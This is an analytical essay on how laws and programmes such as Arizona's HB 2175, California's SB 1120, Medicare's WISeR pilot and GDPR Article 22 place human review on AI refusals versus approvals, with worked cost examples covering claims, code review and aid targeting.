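Nobody has settled who is responsible when a cleared scan turns out to show a tumour. The instructions for most radiology AI hold the health professional who uses it responsible for every decision, which makes little sense when no professional saw the scan. Nash and colleagues report that some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital, and they expect the courts to play a large part in deciding.

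The question is still hypothetical in Britain, because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report. Data protection law may also give patients the right to refuse a fully automated decision, so hospitals would have to keep human reading available for them. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported AI working alone. They also worry that radiologists would see mostly difficult cases and might lose their sense of what a normal scan looks like.

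*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program* describes a compromise at a clinic in Singapore. Since January 2025, doctors there have been able to review and act on a chest X-ray that the AI calls normal before a radiologist reports it. The radiologist's report follows by the next day. Patients wait less, and a missed finding goes uncorrected for about a day, but the clinic saves no radiologist time.

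### Conditions that most AI outputs lack

The case for clearance depends on features of screening that an organisation is unlikely to find in its own AI outputs. A mammogram is a standard set of four images, and the AI checks it only for signs of cancer. A contract can be defective in hundreds of ways, and an evaluator that can assess the payment terms with high confidence may be unable to assess the governing law.

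Screening programmes also learn, through years of biopsies and later diagnoses, which scans contained cancer, so researchers can measure the AI and the radiologists against the same standard. By contrast, a bad contract clause may go unnoticed until a dispute, and most clauses never reach one. An organisation that can't count the defects its human reviewers miss can't tell whether clearing outputs without human review would be worse.

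The AI can also decline to judge the 40% of mammograms it is uncertain about, because radiologists already have time set aside to read them. An organisation that turns to AI because it has no reviewers left will be under pressure to let the evaluator clear nearly everything, which is the setting at which it misses the most problems.

Some office work comes closer to these conditions. A company that receives thousands of invoices could let an AI clear those that match the order and the delivery note, since the question is narrow and a later audit would find many of the mistakes. But suppliers could learn what the AI clears and write invoices to suit it, a risk that doesn't arise with tumours.

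## Rules that let AI approve people's claims but not refuse them

A company that lets software pay invoices nobody has read risks paying a few wrong ones. When an insurer, a bank or an aid agency decides on a person's claim, a wrong refusal can leave that person without treatment, a loan or food. Several laws therefore require human involvement before a claim is refused, but leave software free to approve claims. The AI's approval can be final, as it can when AI clears normal scans, but here the human is involved to protect the person who would otherwise be refused.

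### Insurers' refusals in Arizona and California

American health insurers often make doctors ask permission before treating a patient, a step known as prior authorisation. They can refuse the request, or a later claim for payment, on the ground that the treatment isn't medically necessary.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) took effect after 30 June 2026. Before an insurer refuses a claim or a prior authorisation as medically unnecessary, its medical director must individually review the refusal, but approvals need no review. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

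The law never mentions AI. An earlier version of the bill would have barred insurers from using AI to refuse a claim on any medical ground, and would have made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to refuse one without individual review. The enacted text drops both provisions and covers only refusals based on medical necessity. Arizona already required a medical director to sign refusals of prior authorisation, according to a summary by the Arizona Legislature, so the new duties are to review each case individually and to do the same for claims.

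The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) says the law bans AI from making the final decision. That describes the law's aim fairly, but a director who glances at the patient's file and then follows the AI's recommendation has arguably not relied "solely" on it.

California's law, which has applied since January 2025, is more explicit. According to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may refuse or reduce a request, but staff need no licence to approve one. The insurer must give the requesting doctor the name and direct phone number of whoever refused or reduced the request.

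The more natural reading of the California law lets software approve claims. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which could include approvals, but that sentence refers back to the rule on refusals and changes.

The ban on delay is harder to apply, because an AI that approves easy requests at once leaves the others waiting for a clinician, though perhaps no longer than they would have waited without the AI. The law caps the wait, normally at five business days after the insurer has the information it needs, and 72 hours in urgent cases.

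### Medicare's pilot of AI reviews

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there need advance approval for services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections into the spine. Technology companies review the requests and may use AI.

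According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Approvals don't need human review, and CMS wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible. A doctor can also treat the patient without requesting prior authorization and then submit the claim. In that case, a clinician reviews every claim before Medicare pays, including valid ones.

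Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company receives a share of Medicare's average regional spending on the service for each qualifying refusal. It gets nothing if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal, and CMS cuts its pay for inaccurate or late decisions. Doctors can resubmit a refused request any number of times and discuss it with a clinician.

A formal appeal is possible only against a refused claim, so the patient must have the procedure first and risk paying for it. A patient who gives up after the first refusal triggers no appeal or resubmission, so if that refusal was wrong, the company keeps its payment unless an audit finds the mistake.

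The pilot faces opposition in Congress. In July, the Senate defeated an attempt to end it in a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*). The stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, and the next spending bill could revive the ban.

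### When a score counts as the decision

European law covers a wider range of decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision, so the human becomes involved after the refusal.

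Article 22 of the GDPR does not distinguish approvals from refusals. But the examples in the preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement, and people rarely contest a loan approval.

A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having software produce a score and a person sign whatever the score implies. The EU Court of Justice ruled on a case like this in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it declined to give details. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

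The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the lender that makes the formal decision can't explain the score, and the agency that can explain it hasn't made a formal decision. In this case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

The SCHUFA test, "draws strongly", is stricter than Arizona's "solely". A medical director who reads some of each file and follows the AI's recommendation in 99 cases out of 100 might satisfy the Arizona law. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the same pattern would suggest that the software was making the decisions, although the director would have a good defence if they had reached the same conclusions independently.

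| Rule | Human required before a refusal | Human required before an approval | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical director reviews each refusal for medical necessity | No | In force since July 2026 |
| California SB 1120 | Competent licensed clinician decides | Probably not | In force since January 2025 |
| WISeR, request in advance | Clinician reviews each refusal | No | Running in six states |
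| WISeR, claim after treatment | Clinician reviews each claim | Yes | Running in six states |
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | In principle, the same | In force since 2018 |

### Whether the required human makes a difference

The best-known evidence that required human review can be a formality predates these insurance laws. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, with The Capitol Forum, reported that the insurer Cigna used software to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of approved tests and treatments. Claims that didn't match went to a Cigna doctor to refuse. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

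At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, compared with 75,000 hours at 15 minutes each. Cigna replied that the software only matched codes, did not use AI and helped it pay doctors faster. Patients sued in California later that year. In March 2025 a federal judge, ruling on the legal arguments and not the facts, dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including the argument that their insurance plans had promised a decision by a medical director.

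Batch approval may still be common. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes reviewers who study the complex cases, spot-check the rest and approve the whole batch. The article gives no figures and comes from a company that promotes its own approach to claims. Arizona's individual review requirement appears to rule out this practice for refusals on medical grounds.

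Under WISeR, requiring a clinician has not kept refusals rare. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that one contractor, Cohere Health in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals, but that officials estimated 62% of requests there succeeded at the first attempt. If an AI may only approve, whatever it doesn't approve goes to a clinician, and under WISeR that clinician works for a company that earns money from refusals. The same newsletter's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that CMS's actuary warned of an incentive to refuse as many claims as possible.

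The safeguard against that incentive looks weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot and found that a low quality score cuts a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, and that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Suppose a company has 1,000 justified refusals and adds 200 unjustified ones that nobody contests. Even after a 10% cut, it earns as much as it would from 1,080 refusals at the full rate. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot, and those threats may matter more than the score.

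Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, reads the same records as evidence of widespread delays and refusals, and of reported harm to patients. Hanson is more cautious. In letters to the companies, CMS complained of backlogs, blank decision letters and, at one company, patterns of refusals that raised questions, but the letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed. Delay is better documented. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

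The pilot has reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Treatment counts can't settle that because they don't show how patients fared without the care.

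Appeals expose few of the mistakes careless reviewers make, because patients rarely appeal. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's law, cited data showing that insurers refused more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2% of those refusals, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*. Patients may not know that they can appeal, or may be too ill to try.

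A careless reviewer of refusals is easier to detect than a careless approver. An attentive approver agrees with nearly all of a good evaluator's passes, whereas a careful human in the running example would overturn 68% of its rejections. A clinician who upheld 99% of refusals would almost certainly not be reading the claims, unless the AI's refusals were far more accurate than in this example, though automation bias could produce the same pattern in someone who does read them. A regulator could check reviewers by including some refused claims that experts have judged valid.

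### Working out where the human should go

A human is most useful on the decision whose mistakes do more lasting harm. That depends on what a mistake costs and on whether anyone will notice it and be able to put it right. If a mistake costs C, someone notices it with probability n, and a correction then undoes a share u of the harm, the harm that remains on average is

C(1 − nu)

The figures below are invented, but they show how notice and correction can separate two mistakes that start out equally bad.

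| Mistake | Initial harm | Chance someone notices | Share then undone | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an invalid claim | $1,000 | 50% | 80% | $600 |
| Refusing a valid claim | $1,000 | 10% | 50% | $950 |
| Releasing a faulty code change | $10,000 | 100% | 20% | $8,000 |
| Blocking a sound code change | $10,000 | 90% | 90% | $1,900 |

An insurer can find a wrong payment in its own accounts and recover the money, but it learns of a wrong refusal only if the patient complains, and approving the claim later can't undo weeks of pain. In software, a programmer whose good change is blocked usually objects the same day, but a faulty release may corrupt payments that can't be reversed even if everyone notices the fault.

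These amounts can replace A and R in the running example. A human who re-reads the 875 rejections rescues 475 sound items but also releases 120 defective ones, so the gain is 475R − 120A. A human who reads the 9,125 passed items stops 70 defective ones, a gain of 70A. If reviewers cost $100 an hour and take 15 minutes per item, re-reading the rejections costs about $22,000 and reading the passed items costs about $228,000.

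| | Gain from re-reading rejections (cost $22,000) | Gain from reading passed items (cost $228,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | $379,000 | $42,000 |
| Code changes | −$57,500 | $560,000 |

For claims, the human should review only the refusals, as the Arizona law requires. For code changes, the human should read what the AI passes and leave its rejections in place, which is veto-only authority with no override. The result for code changes is close. If the evaluator's objections helped the human catch 90% of the rejected defects instead of 70%, re-reading the rejections would gain about $582,000, and the organisation should allow overrides.

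Under the claims rule, the AI and the human together would pay 220 invalid claims, compared with 150 if a human read every claim. Random audits of approvals would help catch people who have learned what the software approves, and the insurer can recover some of the money it wrongly paid.

Insurers may not reach this result on their own, because an insurer that counted only its own money would see 475 extra payments instead of the gain shown in the table. It would have good financial reasons to make the review of refusals as brief as Cigna's reportedly was, so the law has to require that a human review them, and someone outside the company has to check that the review is real.

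### When approving one person means refusing another

The rule assumes that approving one claim doesn't use up the money for another, which is rarely true of humanitarian aid. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model that ranks households for aid and plans a queue within a fixed budget. The queue goes to a person, who judges and vetoes. Nowak's rule is that the system "may not reject anyone on its own".

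Nowak has not yet trained AllotNet on real data. He trained and tested it on millions of simulated choices by an invented population whose preferences he had fixed in advance. It passed all 16 planned checks, though he says two of them are weaker than their titles suggest. The results show that the model can recover preset preferences, but they don't show how aid workers would treat its queue.

An earlier aid programme in Togo shows what such a queue could do. Nowak cites figures for its software, which used mobile-phone data to rank households and find the poorest 29%. In a rural evaluation, 47% of the households it selected were in that group, and it missed 53% of the households that were. Out of 1,000 households, it would select 290, about 136 of them correctly, and miss about 154 others that were among the poorest.

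If an equally accurate system only ranked households in a queue, and the money ran out after 290 of them, the same 154 would miss out even though nobody had rejected them. Their place in the queue would decide the outcome, much as applicants are in effect rejected by software when a recruiter reads only the top-rated applications. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking would count as the decision.

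A person therefore has to examine some households near and below the point where the money runs out. A random sample would show how many eligible households the ranking puts too low, and households that know their position can challenge it. Checking the top of the ranking is still useful because removing an ineligible household frees a place, but the aid worker needs to know who is further down to fill that place well.

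Better software alone is unlikely to remove the problem soon. Nowak cites a review of 42 anti-poverty schemes in 25 countries, each of which missed at least 44% of the people it was meant to reach. He also doesn't treat human oversight as a guarantee. He has adopted the EU AI Act's oversight duties for systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, though these would apply to an aid charity only when it acts for a public authority.

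### When both mistakes are grave

Suppose an AI assesses whether children are safe at home. Passing a dangerous home could lead to a child's death, and wrongly flagging a safe one could separate a family. It is therefore worth having people review both passed and flagged cases, so the AI should not make either decision alone. Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking arrangement, in which a second person decides whenever the AI and the first person disagree, suits such cases better. At the running example's rates, it would miss 87 dangerous homes, compared with 150 for social workers without the AI.

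WISeR is a less obvious case. CMS argues that the procedures WISeR covers can cause pain, bleeding and infection in patients who don't need them, so a wrong approval can hurt the patient as well as waste money. Yet CMS doesn't require a human to check approvals given before treatment, when a check could still prevent the procedure. It does require a clinician to review every claim submitted after treatment, when a wrong approval only wastes money.

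The usual defence of these rules is that the patient's own doctor has already examined them and asked for the procedure. That is a good human check for most doctors, but a poor one for those CMS suspects of ordering needless procedures for profit. CMS could let software approve requests from doctors with good records and have a clinician read some of the approvals for everyone else. It instead plans a "gold card" that would generally exempt doctors with high approval rates from review. If those rates came from automatic approvals that no human had checked, they would show only that the doctors' requests satisfied the software.

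A short pause can sometimes make a serious decision less serious. For example, a bank's software might hold a large transfer that looks like a scam until staff have phoned the customer. The hold does little harm if they call within the hour, but if they take a week, the customer could lose a house they are trying to buy. Software that may hold but not refuse therefore needs a deadline, and the bank has to decide in advance whether the money moves if nobody has called by then.
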